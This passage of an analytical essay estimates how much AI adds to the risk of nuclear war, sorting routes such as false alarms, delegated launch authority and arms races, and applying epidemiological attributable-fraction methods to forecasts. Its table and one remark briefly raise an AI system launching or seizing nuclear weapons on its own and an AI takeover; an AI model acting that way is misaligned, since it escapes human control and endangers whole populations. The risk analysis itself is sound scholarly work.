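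Singer's confidence in leaders is weakest here. He argues that they would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, but automation bias can affect that judgement itself, because leaders base it partly on the machine's output. Singer himself reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, and that AI-made fakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Ordering a launch is a much bigger step than sharing a fake picture, and a leader in a nuclear crisis would presumably have better sources than social media. Guest lists whether those sources are vulnerable as an open question.

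AI could also speed up conventional fighting, so that commanders have to react faster and have less chance to notice a misunderstanding. Singer's example is the boost-glide hypersonic weapon, which manoeuvres around sensors so that the defender detects it late. A traditional warning system gives leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and he thinks these weapons could cut that to under ten minutes. He adds that groups under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas suggested. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first few days, and there was time to discard them.

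Singer's argument about lost time is persuasive, but AI's share in that loss is less clear. He describes AI as helping these weapons steer and navigate. If states would have built them anyway with somewhat worse conventional guidance, then much of the lost time belongs in the reference world too. He proposes regulating the missiles, which might well work but would reduce nuclear risk with or without AI. Less time is at most a contributing route, since a person still gives the order.

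Autonomous weapons with conventional warheads could also leave people less time to decide, if the weapons of two countries fired on each other before either government understood what was happening. For such a clash to become nuclear without a human decision, someone would have to connect these weapons to nuclear systems. Guest thinks that even then, the poor communications on a typical battlefield would slow the escalation. He also notes that fighting between nuclear powers has not always escalated.

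In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke asked whether autonomous weapons could by themselves cause a catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They thought it unlikely in the near term. On one estimate, an attack with cheap drones that killed 100,000 people might cost only $40 million, but they doubted that anyone could buy enough drones to kill more, citing a 2019 forecast that about 2,000 attack drones would be sold worldwide over a decade. That forecast now looks far too low, since Singer describes Iran firing thousands of drones and missiles in a single war. Their broader conclusion, that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons has significantly higher catastrophic potential than drone swarms, does not depend on the forecast.

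### Weapons that can no longer hide

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive an attack mainly because the attacker doesn't know where they are. AI could help a state find them by searching far more sensor data than human analysts could read. AI-assisted cyber operations might also make a state doubt that its weapons would work when it needed them. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first, even if they are actually safe.

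On this route, AI gives one side a capability (or the reputation for one), and people on the other side decide how to respond, perhaps by raising the alert level and then firing. No AI system launches anything. AI contributes to a war of this kind, which would also be possible without it. Guest writes that for much of the Cold War the United States could supposedly follow Soviet submarines by tracking them as they left port, and no nuclear strike resulted.

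He gives further reasons for doubt. Missiles in silos don't depend on hiding, and an attacker who found every mobile launcher would still have to destroy nearly all of them at once. The SIPRI researchers likewise expect the larger arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term. They are more worried about the small forces of states such as India, North Korea and Pakistan. China is adding warheads, probably in part because it is concerned about advanced American conventional weapons, which the researchers expect to become more autonomous.

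Conventional weapons with AI have already hit parts of a nuclear deterrent. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and in 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to name drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Optimists and pessimists could both cite the episode, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened if Russia had thought its whole deterrent was at stake.

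### Racing, and attacking a rival's AI

Singer's remaining mechanism is the arms race, which he thinks AI makes worse than earlier weapons did. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and its smaller navy remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with a far smaller arsenal. Leaders don't think they could accept being that far behind in AI, because they suspect that a small lead might become decisive and then permanent. They also can't count a rival's AI the way they count ships, so they have to guess, and Singer expects them to overestimate. He compares this with the 1950s "missile gap", a mistaken belief in a Soviet advantage, which he thinks contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

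AI is a background cause here. A research budget leads to a nuclear launch only through later decisions about deployments, alliances, a particular crisis, going to war, and using nuclear weapons. Great powers also raced each other long before AI. There is fairly good evidence that AI is now feeding a race. Singer quotes an American national security strategy according to which AI "will decide the future", and a Chinese five-year plan that promises "extraordinary measures". But the case that the race will end in war is an argument from analogy. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think states were yet racing to AGI, which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work.

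They do worry about a state believing that a rival is about to build AGI and could then dominate everyone else. Such a state would have a strong incentive to stop the programme by sabotage or by bombing data centres. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the attack could lead to a great-power war and then a nuclear one.

A preventive war over AI could turn nuclear without any AI system doing anything. The attacker might be wrong about the rival's AI, which might not even work. But the war could not happen in a world with no advanced AI, because there would be no AI programme to attack. Nuclear war would also require several human decisions, at a minimum the attack, the response and the first use of nuclear weapons. AI's role is contributing, because the crisis arises from fear of it.

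The evidence consists of argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves weaken by questioning whether a narrow lead in AI would bring domination. Competitors might stay close behind, for instance by stealing the leader's model. A government that believed this would have less reason to attack. But leaders tend to worry about a rival's lead, and a government that feared domination might attack even if the fear was mistaken.

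### New routes and old ones

The SIPRI paper leaves open whether military AI creates new nuclear risks, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether. Sorting the seven routes gives at least a partial answer. Only two, an AI system acting on its own and a preventive attack on an AI programme, are impossible without AI. False alarms, short warning times, vulnerable missiles, arms races and delegated launch authority are all older than modern AI, though AI might make them more dangerous. This mostly agrees with Singer's view that humans would start the war. It doesn't establish his further claim that AI is already making them more likely to do so, because he lists ways AI could add to the danger without weighing them against ways it could help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might make military decisions more reliable. Guest mentions an article, co-written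 by NATO's director for nuclear policy, arguing that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, but did not find it particularly convincing.

Guest estimated, mostly from reading he did in early 2022, that nuclear war over the next 30 years was about 30% more likely than if none of his four pathways had any effect. He attributed roughly 45% of the increase to weaker retaliatory forces, 30% to delegated launch authority, 20% to bad information and 5% to autonomous weapons. He stressed that these were subjective views with no model behind them. The estimates assume that nobody builds transformative AI, so they leave out an AI takeover, and they don't count arms racing or preventive attack as separate pathways.

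Guest's 30% for delegation looks hard to reconcile with Singer's view that delegation won't happen, but some of the disagreement is about labels. Guest's discussion of delegation includes cases where a person keeps formal authority but defers too readily to a machine's warning. By the three questions, those cases belong under misleading output because a person still gives the order. Moving them there would lower his percentage for delegation and raise the one for misleading output without changing his total.

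The table rates the evidence for each of the seven routes. No route has ever led to a nuclear war, so none has strong evidence. "Moderate" means that people have observed some steps in the route in the real world, and "weak" means that the case rests on argument, analogy or simulation. A weak rating doesn't mean that the route is unlikely.

| Route | AI's role | Strength of the evidence | Intermediate cause |
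|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system launches or seizes weapons on its own | Direct | Weak | None needed |
| A government delegates launch authority to a machine | Direct | Weak; leaders have delegated only to people | None needed, though a crisis could prompt it |
| False or misleading output in early warning and decision support | Contributing | Moderate; false alarms and automation bias are real | Usually a crisis |
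| Less time to decide | Contributing | Moderate that time is shrinking, weak that AI is the reason | A crisis or conventional war |
| AI-enabled tracking or cyber operations threaten a state's ability to retaliate | Contributing | Moderate for small arsenals, weak for large ones | A crisis in which a state fears a first strike |
| Arms racing | Background | Moderate that AI feeds a race, weak that the race leads to war | Great-power war |
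| Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme | Contributing | Weak | Great-power war |

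## Calculating AI's counterfactual share

Guest guessed that his four pathways make nuclear war about 30% more likely over 30 years. If the risk without AI would be 100 units, the risk with AI is 130, and the extra 30 units are 23% of the total. AI's share of the risk is therefore 23%, not 30%. Epidemiologists make the same conversion when they calculate attributable fractions, and they have argued for decades about what the result means, so most of the mistakes someone could make with AI's share have already been written about.

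### From smokers to possible futures

In 1953 M. L. Levin estimated how much lung cancer was due to smoking. The calculation needs two quantities: the fraction of people who smoke, $p$, and the relative risk, $RR$, which is how many times as likely smokers are to get the disease. If non-smokers have a risk of $r$, smokers have a risk of $RR \times r$, and the average over everybody is

$$P(D) = p \cdot RR \cdot r + (1-p)\,r = r\,[1 + p(RR-1)].$$

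If smokers had only the non-smokers' risk, the average would be $r$. Subtracting $r$ from the total and dividing by the total gives Levin's formula:

$$\text{attributable fraction} = \frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}.$$

Levin's relative risks ranged from 3.6 to 13.4, and 50% to 96% of people in his populations smoked, which gives attributable fractions from 56% to 92%.

For nuclear war, possible futures take the place of people. If every future contains the AI in question, $p$ is 1 and the formula simplifies to $1 - 1/RR$. With the invented risks of 20% with AI and 8% without it, the relative risk is 2.5 and the share is 60%, as before. The 20% already averages over fast and slow AI progress, so there is no need to multiply by $p$ again. But a particular development, such as an all-out AI race, might happen in only half of the futures. If the risk is 20% with a race and 8% without one, the average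 is 14%, and the race accounts for 6 of those 14 points, or 43%. Two people who agree about how dangerous a race is could therefore give different shares because they disagree about how likely it is.

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, for example, the median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said an invasion would roughly double their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. If we treat those two medians as one person's view and set the overall forecast at 1, the quarter of futures with an invasion contribute 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The other three quarters contribute the remaining 0.5, so the risk without an invasion is 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67. An invasion that doubles the forecast therefore triples the risk compared with no invasion, but it accounts for only a third of the total, even if the invasion causes the entire difference.

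That last condition matters a great deal. The usual definition (Levine, 2006, *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*) uses the probability of disease among unexposed people as its baseline, but exposed and unexposed people may differ in other ways. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that someone could use this method to calculate the share of heart disease due to visiting the doctor. People who often see doctors do have more heart disease, but the formula doesn't account for which came first.

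The repair is to compare the world with one in which somebody has *set* the exposure to zero. Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, uses the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl for this. Applied to AI, it reads

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{war}) - P(\text{war} \mid do(\text{no AI}))}{P(\text{war})},$$

where $do(\text{no AI})$ stands for pressing Ord's button, as opposed to learning that AI will stall. The counterfactual share needs this version of the formula.

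Levine also asks analysts to name the intervention, a step that is easy to skip. Diet and exercise, liposuction and a famine would all reduce obesity, but with very different effects on the number of deaths. AI progress could likewise stop because of a negotiated agreement, a depression or a bombing campaign against data centres. Bombing might well start a nuclear war, although the calculation is meant to measure how much stopping AI progress would reduce that risk.

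### Does AI account for most of the risk?

When $p$ equals 1, the share is $1 - 1/RR$, which exceeds one half only when $RR$ exceeds 2. So AI accounts for most nuclear war risk only if it more than doubles the probability of nuclear war.

American courts have used the same test for a similar purpose. In a 2004 case about silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required evidence of a "doubling of the risk" before it would accept that implants had caused a particular woman's cancer, because a doubled risk makes the implants more likely than not the cause.

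The test makes the commenter's guess that AI accounts for a majority of the risk much easier to argue with. Anyone who puts the 30-year risk at 20% and attributes most of it to AI has to believe that the risk without AI would be under 10%, which means AI more than doubles it. Guest's relative risk of 1.3 is far below that, though the pathways he left out might add a lot. Averaged across all futures, AI would have to raise the risk by about as much as news of an invasion of Taiwan would raise the median expert's forecast. That isn't absurd, but it is a large increase to expect from a technology that mostly affects the background conditions of a crisis.

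To account for more than half of the risk, a development that might not happen has to raise it by more than one that is sure to happen. Levin's formula exceeds one half when $p(RR-1) > 1$, so an AI race that occurs in half of all futures would have to more than triple the risk, and one that occurs in a quarter of them would have to multiply it by more than five.

### Longer periods, smaller shares

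It matters whether AI doubles the risk per year or the risk over the whole period. Suppose AI doubles the annual chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1% and keeps it there. The formula for at least one war in $n$ years gives:

| Period | Risk at 0.5% a year | Risk at 1% a year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 30 years | 14.0% | 26.0% | 46% |
| 100 years | 39.4% | 63.4% | 38% |

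AI doubles the annual risk of war in every row, but its share of the risk falls as the period gets longer. Over a longer period, more of the possible futures would have had a war without AI, and a future with a war counts once, however many causes could have produced one. Over a long enough period, war becomes nearly certain with or without AI, so AI's share approaches zero.

In this example, AI would have to multiply the annual chance of nuclear war by about 2.2 to account for half of the risk over 30 years, and by about 3.1 to account for half over a century. In the running illustration, AI's share likewise falls as the period gets longer. The annual rates behind the 20% and 8% figures give a share of 63% for a single year, 60% for 30 years and 54% for a century.

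Webster's fraction for disease also depends on age in principle, but the effect is barely noticeable for most of the diseases he studied because they are rare. The risk of nuclear war, at half a percent a year over several decades, is high enough to make this kind of dependence noticeable.

A longer period can also raise AI's share at first if AI's effect is delayed, because the period then includes more of the years in which AI matters. If AI leaves the annual chance of nuclear war at 0.5% for ten years and then doubles it, the risk over 30 years is 22.2% and AI's share is 37%, compared with 46% if the doubling starts at once. Anyone reporting a share could avoid a lot of confusion by also reporting the annual multiplier and when it starts.

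### Wars that AI helped to cause

Suppose AI sets off a nuclear war in 2035, but without AI the same two governments would have fought one in 2050. A nuclear war happens in the 30 years to 2056 with or without AI, so the 2035 war adds nothing to AI's share of the risk over that period, even though AI caused it.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew this distinction in 1988, and *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains it in terms of what the exposure was necessary for. Without the exposure, the person in an excess case would not have got the disease by the end of the study, and the person in an etiologic case would not have got it *when they did*. Every excess case is also etiologic, but not every etiologic case is excess. The counterfactual share is an excess fraction, whereas the causal fraction, which is the fraction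 of wars that AI helped to cause, also includes wars that AI only brought forward.

The two are easy to compare if we assume that AI doubles the annual risk from 0.5% to 1% by adding a new source of wars and leaving the old ones unchanged. Over 30 years, about 26 of 100 futures have a war, and AI causes the war in 13 of them. Twelve of those 13 futures would otherwise have stayed peaceful, and in the other one AI brought forward a war that would have happened anyway. Over a century, 63 futures have a war and AI causes about 32 of them, but only 24 of those 32 futures would otherwise have been peaceful. The other eight or so are wars brought forward, and they account for the missing share in the last row of the table. AI's causal fraction includes these wars, so it is about 50% in every row.

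Which number to use depends on the question. Bringing a war forward by fifteen years takes away fifteen years of peace, which most people would count as a harm, and *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count something as a cause even if the event would otherwise have happened later. But a planner who wants to know in how many possible futures a ban on some AI system would prevent nuclear war needs the excess fraction.

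The gap between AI's share of the risk and its part in the wars also depends on how much AI's route to war overlaps with the others. Gatto and Campbell give the example of an exposed person who falls ill if one further ingredient is present, while two other ingredients together would cause the illness without the exposure. If each ingredient has a 40% chance of being present, 6.4% of exposed people have all the ingredients for both mechanisms. If the mechanisms share an ingredient, so that only two are needed in all, 16% do. Routes to nuclear war probably share many ingredients. False alarms from an AI system and from an ordinary radar fault both need a tense crisis before anyone would act on them, so the futures in which AI starts a war are disproportionately ones already in danger of war. AI's share of the risk could then considerably understate its part in the wars.

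Timing is only half of the problem, because AI may also prevent wars. Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did happen. Applied to AI, it is the gross effect from the count of 100 futures. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far two overall risks can pin it down. If nothing distorts the comparison between the two worlds, and AI raises the risk,

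$$\frac{P_{\text{projected}} - P_{\text{reference}}}{P_{\text{projected}}} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(P_{\text{projected}},\; 1 - P_{\text{reference}})}{P_{\text{projected}}}.$$

With 20% and 8%, the limits are 60% (0.12/0.20) and 100% (0.20/0.20), the same range as the count gave. Tian and Pearl prove that the range cannot be narrowed using only these two numbers. They also show that the share is exactly 60% if we assume AI never prevents a war.

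Assuming "no prevention" may be reasonable for a poison, but it is hard to defend for AI, since better warning could stop a launch. We can narrow the range without that assumption. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, show how much it helps to know where a cause does harm and where it does good. Suppose leaders rush new systems into service in half of all futures and test them first in the other half, and the risk without AI is 8% in both. With AI, the risk is 38% under the hasty leaders and 2% under the careful ones. The averages are still 20% with AI and 8% without, but we now know that AI adds at least 30 points in half of the futures, or 15 points overall. AI was therefore necessary for at least 15 of every 20 wars. The range narrows to between 75% and 100%, while the net effect is still 12 points.

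The doubling test therefore works in only one direction. AI is necessary for most of the wars that happen if it more than doubles the risk, but it may be necessary for most of them even if it doesn't, because it may also prevent other wars. *Epidemiological evidence in law* makes the same point about lung cancer claims in South Korea, where a relative risk below 2 leaves open whether smoking was the more likely cause. So a commenter who meant only that AI would be necessary for most of the wars that happen could be right even if AI barely changes the total risk. The claim that most of the risk would disappear without AI is true only if AI more than doubles it.

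### Why the risk "given advanced AI" is not the effect of AI

Forecasters are usually asked for the chance of nuclear war *given* some development in AI, and rarely for the chance without AI, so their answers may not be suitable to use directly in the formula.

A hypothetical case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of all possible worlds are tense and half are calm. AI races break out in 80% of the tense worlds and 20% of the calm ones, because tension makes governments more likely to race. AI has no effect on the risk of nuclear war, which is 20% in tense worlds and 4% in calm ones.

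Now ask a perfectly informed forecaster for the risk given a race. Races happen in half of all worlds, and 80% of the worlds with a race are tense, so the answer is

$$0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 16.8\%.$$

Only 20% of the worlds without a race are tense, so there the answer is

$$0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 7.2\%.$$

Both answers are correct, but putting them into the formula gives a share of (16.8 − 7.2)/16.8, or 57%, to a race that has no effect on the risk of war. This is what statisticians call confounding. Tension makes both races and war more likely, so war is more likely when there is a race, even though the race doesn't cause it.

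Webster uses a standard correction known as the adjustment formula. It takes the risk in each kind of world and weights it by how common that kind of world is overall:

$$P(\text{war} \mid do(\text{race})) = \sum_z P(\text{war} \mid \text{race}, z)\,P(z),$$

where $z$ is tense or calm. The naive calculation used the weights among worlds with a race, 80% and 20%. The correct weights are 50% and 50%, which give a risk of 12% with a race, 12% without one, and a share of zero. Tian and Pearl have a correction for the probability of necessity that comes to the same thing. It adds to the naive share the difference between the risk observed without a race and the risk if someone had prevented races everywhere, divided by the probability of a race and a war together. Here that is (0.072 − 0.12)/0.084, or −57%, and it cancels the apparent share exactly.

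Whether to adjust for tension depends on whether tension causes races or races cause tension. In a version of the example with the same numbers, races break out by chance in half of all worlds and then cause tension, so that 80% of the racing worlds are tense and 20% of the others are. Every combination of race, tension and war is as probable as before, so a forecaster would still give 16.8% and 7.2%. But preventing a race would now cut the risk of war from 16.8% to 7.2%, so the 57% reflects a real effect, which adjusting for tension would wrongly remove.

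So even accurate forecasts about races, tension and war can't settle which explanation is true without a view about what causes what. In the real case, causation surely runs both ways. Rivalry between the United States and China is one reason they compete over AI, and that competition intensifies the rivalry. A forecaster who agrees should put the effect somewhere between zero and 57%.

The bias can also hide AI's effect. If AI races mostly happened in calm and prosperous worlds, because only those can afford them, AI would seem to protect against war.

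Something like this came up on a real forecasting site during the war in Ukraine. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) describes a market that gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. From the site's other prices, Dynomight worked out a chance of 5.4% if it did not. The natural reading is that a no-fly zone would more than triple the danger, and Dynomight thinks this is probably right. But NATO leaders willing to declare one might also be the kind who would send tanks, and then some of the extra risk comes from the leaders and would remain if they dropped the no-fly zone. (The market put the chance of a declaration at only 5%, so even the naive reading makes it responsible for about a tenth of the total risk.)

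Asking an AI model doesn't avoid the problem. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) shows that models trained to predict observed data also estimate associations rather than the effects of interventions. The error goes away only if the model conditions on variables that block every path by which a common cause links the supposed cause to the outcome.

### How to word the question

Some existing questions give only half of what the formula needs. will_aldred (2024), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a question about nuclear deterrence five years after AGI. It's a good question about the future, but it can't be used to calculate AI's share of the risk. This is partly because there is no matching question about a world without AGI, and partly because forecasters would infer other things about the world from an early AGI, such as how much governments were spending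 on it.

A better method would be to ask the same people two questions about the same event and the same years. The first would ask for the chance of at least one nuclear detonation in war by 2056, with AI developing as they expect. The second might be: "Suppose that AI stops advancing at the start of 2027 and stays at its 2026 level, for reasons that have nothing to do with relations between states. What is the chance in that case?" The clause about reasons is meant to keep forecasters from taking the stop as evidence of a depression or a war. Dynomight's cleanest remedy for confounded markets is to make the decision at random. Nobody will do that with AI, but forecasters can imagine that the stop was random, and the wording is meant to make them do so.

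The question places the AI development before the war, which rules out the possibility that the war, or the approach of one, stopped AI. Dynomight warns that timing alone does not deal with a hidden common cause. To address this, a survey could ask for the risk separately under good and bad relations between the great powers today, then weight the answers by how likely each state of relations is overall. The organisers should fix only conditions that AI hasn't yet influenced, since holding future tension fixed would leave out part of AI's effect.

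Someone who wants to know about the wars AI causes, and not just its net effect, has to ask directly in what fraction of futures AI would prevent a war that would otherwise happen. The question is odd and the answers would be rough, but even a rough answer narrows the range between 60% and 100% in a way that better estimates of the two totals can't.

### Reporting a range

Suppose a group of forecasters puts the risk of nuclear war between 15% and 25% with AI and between 5% and 12% without it. Combining the extremes gives AI a share of the risk from 20% (15 against 12) to 80% (25 against 5). That range is reasonable if the two estimates are unrelated, but they usually are related, because someone pessimistic about nuclear weapons tends to be pessimistic in both cases. If one person answers 25% and 10% and another answers 5% and 2%, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of five, but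 both give AI a 60% share.

Each forecaster's share should be calculated from that forecaster's own pair of answers, because taking the median of each question first can produce a share that no forecaster's answers imply. Suppose three forecasters put the risk with and without AI at 10% and 2%, 20% and 18%, and 30% and 15%. Their shares are 80%, 10% and 50%, with a median of 50%. But the median risk is 20% with AI and 15% without it, which gives a share of 25%, a figure that matches none of the three.

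A useful report would give the spread of these individual shares, along with the event, the years and the reference world. It should keep this spread, which more and better forecasters might narrow, apart from the range for the wars that AI was necessary for, which they could not. (Zhang and colleagues' intervals for medical trials allow for both kinds of uncertainty at once, but a trial has patients to count.)

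### Numbers without a war to count

A sceptic could fairly say that these calculations rest on guesses. Webster had data on nearly 500,000 people from a British health database, and even the smallest group he compared, current smokers, had more than 50,000. No nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so there are no cases to compare, with or without AI.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence about the annual risk. If the annual chance had been 0.5% throughout, the probability of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would be about 67%. At 1% it would be about 45%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.5, and someone who started out thinking the higher figure twice as likely should still think it more likely. The claim about AI concerns this same doubling, from 0.5% to 1%. Nearly all of those 80 years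 also passed without advanced AI, so they provide evidence about the reference world but almost none about the world with advanced AI.

Epidemiology depends on judgement too, but this usual reply only partly answers the objection. Webster's fractions are meaningful only if his causal diagram is correct, and he chose it because it seemed reasonable. Tian and Pearl insist that a ratio of risks can't measure attribution without causal assumptions. But Webster took his counts from the database, whereas for AI and nuclear war we have to use judgement for both the diagram and the counts.

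Williams and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but defend putting numbers on nuclear risk, because people can misread verbal estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it had a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers understood "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. The researchers also cite evidence that rounding precise forecasts into broader categories makes them less accurate. They concede that a number can make an estimate seem more certain than it is, and they advise forecasters to say how confident they are and how they reached their estimate.

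The case for numbers is weaker here than in their survey, because a share combines two guesses, one of them about a world that nobody will ever observe. No outcome could show that a share of 60% was wrong. Levine says that people should ask what purpose such untestable estimates serve. One purpose is to reveal inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone might think that the risk of nuclear war over 30 years is 20%, that it would be 15% without AI, and that AI accounts for most of it. Subtracting shows that AI accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points, so at least one of those beliefs must be wrong.

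## Great-power war as a step between AI and nuclear war

Most people have no intuition for how likely nuclear war would be without AI. They may find it easier to judge how likely the great powers are to fight each other, and how likely such a war is to turn nuclear. AI could change both probabilities. Published estimates of the risk from great-power war are a starting point, although they cover existential catastrophe rather than nuclear war.

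### What Ord's tenth contains

Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and thought a tenth of it would disappear without great-power war. That tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, though he claims only "more than a percentage point". By these estimates, great-power war contributes more to the total than most of the specific risks in his book, and far more than all natural risks together.

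Nuclear war can account for at most 0.1 of these 1.7 points, even if every existential nuclear war needed a great-power war first. Ord gave nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the century, against 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. The rest of the 1.7 points has to come through something else, such as engineered diseases, AI, or weapons not yet invented. Ord's tenth is about existential catastrophe, so it isn't an estimate of how much *nuclear war* depends on great-power war, which is surely a lot more than a tenth.

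### Clare's model

In 2022, after about a year of research and conversations with some 20 experts, Stephen Clare published a model of how conflict between the United States, China, India and Russia could lead to an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of one deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%.

He sorted the pathways into three categories. Tension between great powers could make other risks worse without any fighting, for instance by blocking treaties or speeding up weapons research. A war could cause the catastrophe directly. A war could also leave humanity alive but under a permanent tyranny, or too weak to survive the next disaster. He left tension out of the calculation because he was too unsure how it worked.

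For the other two categories he multiplied conditional probabilities along each pathway. The one that matters most is about future weapons, and he worked it out twice, for futures with and without a great-power war:

| Step, given the one before | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative weapon | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
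| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

If we take 60% for the invention and the middle of each of the other ranges (these are not necessarily his inputs), the product is about 3.8% with a war and 0.8% without one. War has a 35% chance, so scenarios with a war account for about 1.3 percentage points of existential risk. War's contribution in Ord's sense is a little smaller, about 1.1 points, because some of those catastrophes would have happened without a war.

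The remaining pathways add little to Clare's estimate. He started from another researcher's estimate that an American–Russian nuclear exchange has an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, and lowered it to about 5% because the underlying science is disputed. Even a severe winter would have to end civilisation permanently to count towards his total. He put the chance of a permanent tyranny after a war at 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a fatal second disaster at about the same. His total was between 1% and 2% by 2100, and over 99% of it came from future weapons.

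Even if half of all great-power wars turned nuclear, the total would barely change, because so few of those wars would be existential catastrophes. The total therefore doesn't show that a great-power war is unlikely to turn nuclear. Clare's total agrees with Ord's, but he knew Ord's figure when he made his own, so the agreement is weak evidence for either.

Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it left out feedback loops, such as new weapons raising or lowering tension, and important actors. A rogue state might build the dangerous weapon, or a regional crisis might draw in the great powers, as the Balkans did before the First World War. Clare agreed with the criticisms and expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research.

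He also called AI's share of great-power risk a key question, but did not try to answer it. At the time, he didn't think military AI qualified as an arms race. By one estimate, the US spent about $5 billion on defence AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

80,000 Hours' more recent *Great power conflict* puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. Clare gave roughly the same probability for the whole century, so the newer estimate implies more than twice the annual risk. *Great power conflict* also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%, a range that extends much lower than Clare's. The one-in-three figure already takes AI into account, but it has no counterpart for a world without AI, so Clare's question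 is still open.

### How AI could lead to great-power war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race for advanced AI could make the great powers more likely to fight. Two governments that agree about who would win a war usually have a reason to settle without one. But if much of their strength is AI, which existing tests measure badly, both could expect to win. The same could happen if one side went into a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

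A second mechanism is the fear of falling behind, which could be strong if AI systems started rapidly improving their successors and one state quickly gained a decisive lead. It's unclear how much this fear would raise the risk of war. Some researchers think war is most likely when two powers are about equal, in which case a quick overtaking would be safer than a slow one. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. They reply that even an unjustified fear could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

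That last factor operates once a crisis has begun, so it makes wars more dangerous as well as more frequent. The same is true of handing launch decisions to machines and of shorter decision times.

AI could also prevent great-power wars. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might speed up growth and so ease conflicts over scarce resources, help monitor arms control agreements, correct leaders' misperceptions, or let states make promises they can't break. They don't put a probability on these mechanisms or on the ones that could make war more likely, so they give no number for AI's effect on great-power war.

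### More wars and more dangerous wars

The running illustration can supply invented ones. Let $G$ stand for a great-power war and $N$ for a nuclear war, both within the 30 years. The total splits into nuclear wars that follow a great-power war and nuclear wars that don't:

$$P(N) = P(G)\,P(N \mid G) + P(\text{no } G)\,P(N \mid \text{no } G).$$

Great-power war is a step between AI and nuclear war only if the fighting starts before the first nuclear detonation. A peacetime launch on a false alarm therefore belongs in the second term, as does a nuclear war between two smaller powers.

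| Invented figures, 30 years | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of nuclear war if there is one | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of nuclear war if there isn't | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of nuclear war in total | 20% | 8% |

With AI, the total probability of nuclear war is 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.165 + 0.035, or 20%. Without AI, it is 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.035 + 0.045, or 8%. For simplicity, both calculations use the same 5% chance of nuclear war without a great-power war, though AI might well change it. If AI raised that chance to 8%, the total with AI would be about 22%.

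AI adds 12 points, and it does two things to add them: it makes great-power war three times as likely, and it makes each such war more likely to turn nuclear. We can ask how many points each change is worth by making them one at a time. This needs the risk in two worlds that are halfway between the others:

| | 35% of great-power wars turn nuclear | 55% of great-power wars turn nuclear |
|---|---|---|
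| **10% chance of a great-power war** | 8% | 10% |
| **30% chance of a great-power war** | 14% | 20% |

Suppose the risk starts at 8%. If we add the extra wars first, it rises to 14%, and making the wars more dangerous then raises it to 20%, so each change accounts for 6 percentage points. If we make the wars more dangerous first, the risk rises only to 10%, and adding the extra wars then raises it to 20%, so the extra wars account for 10 points and the added danger for 2.

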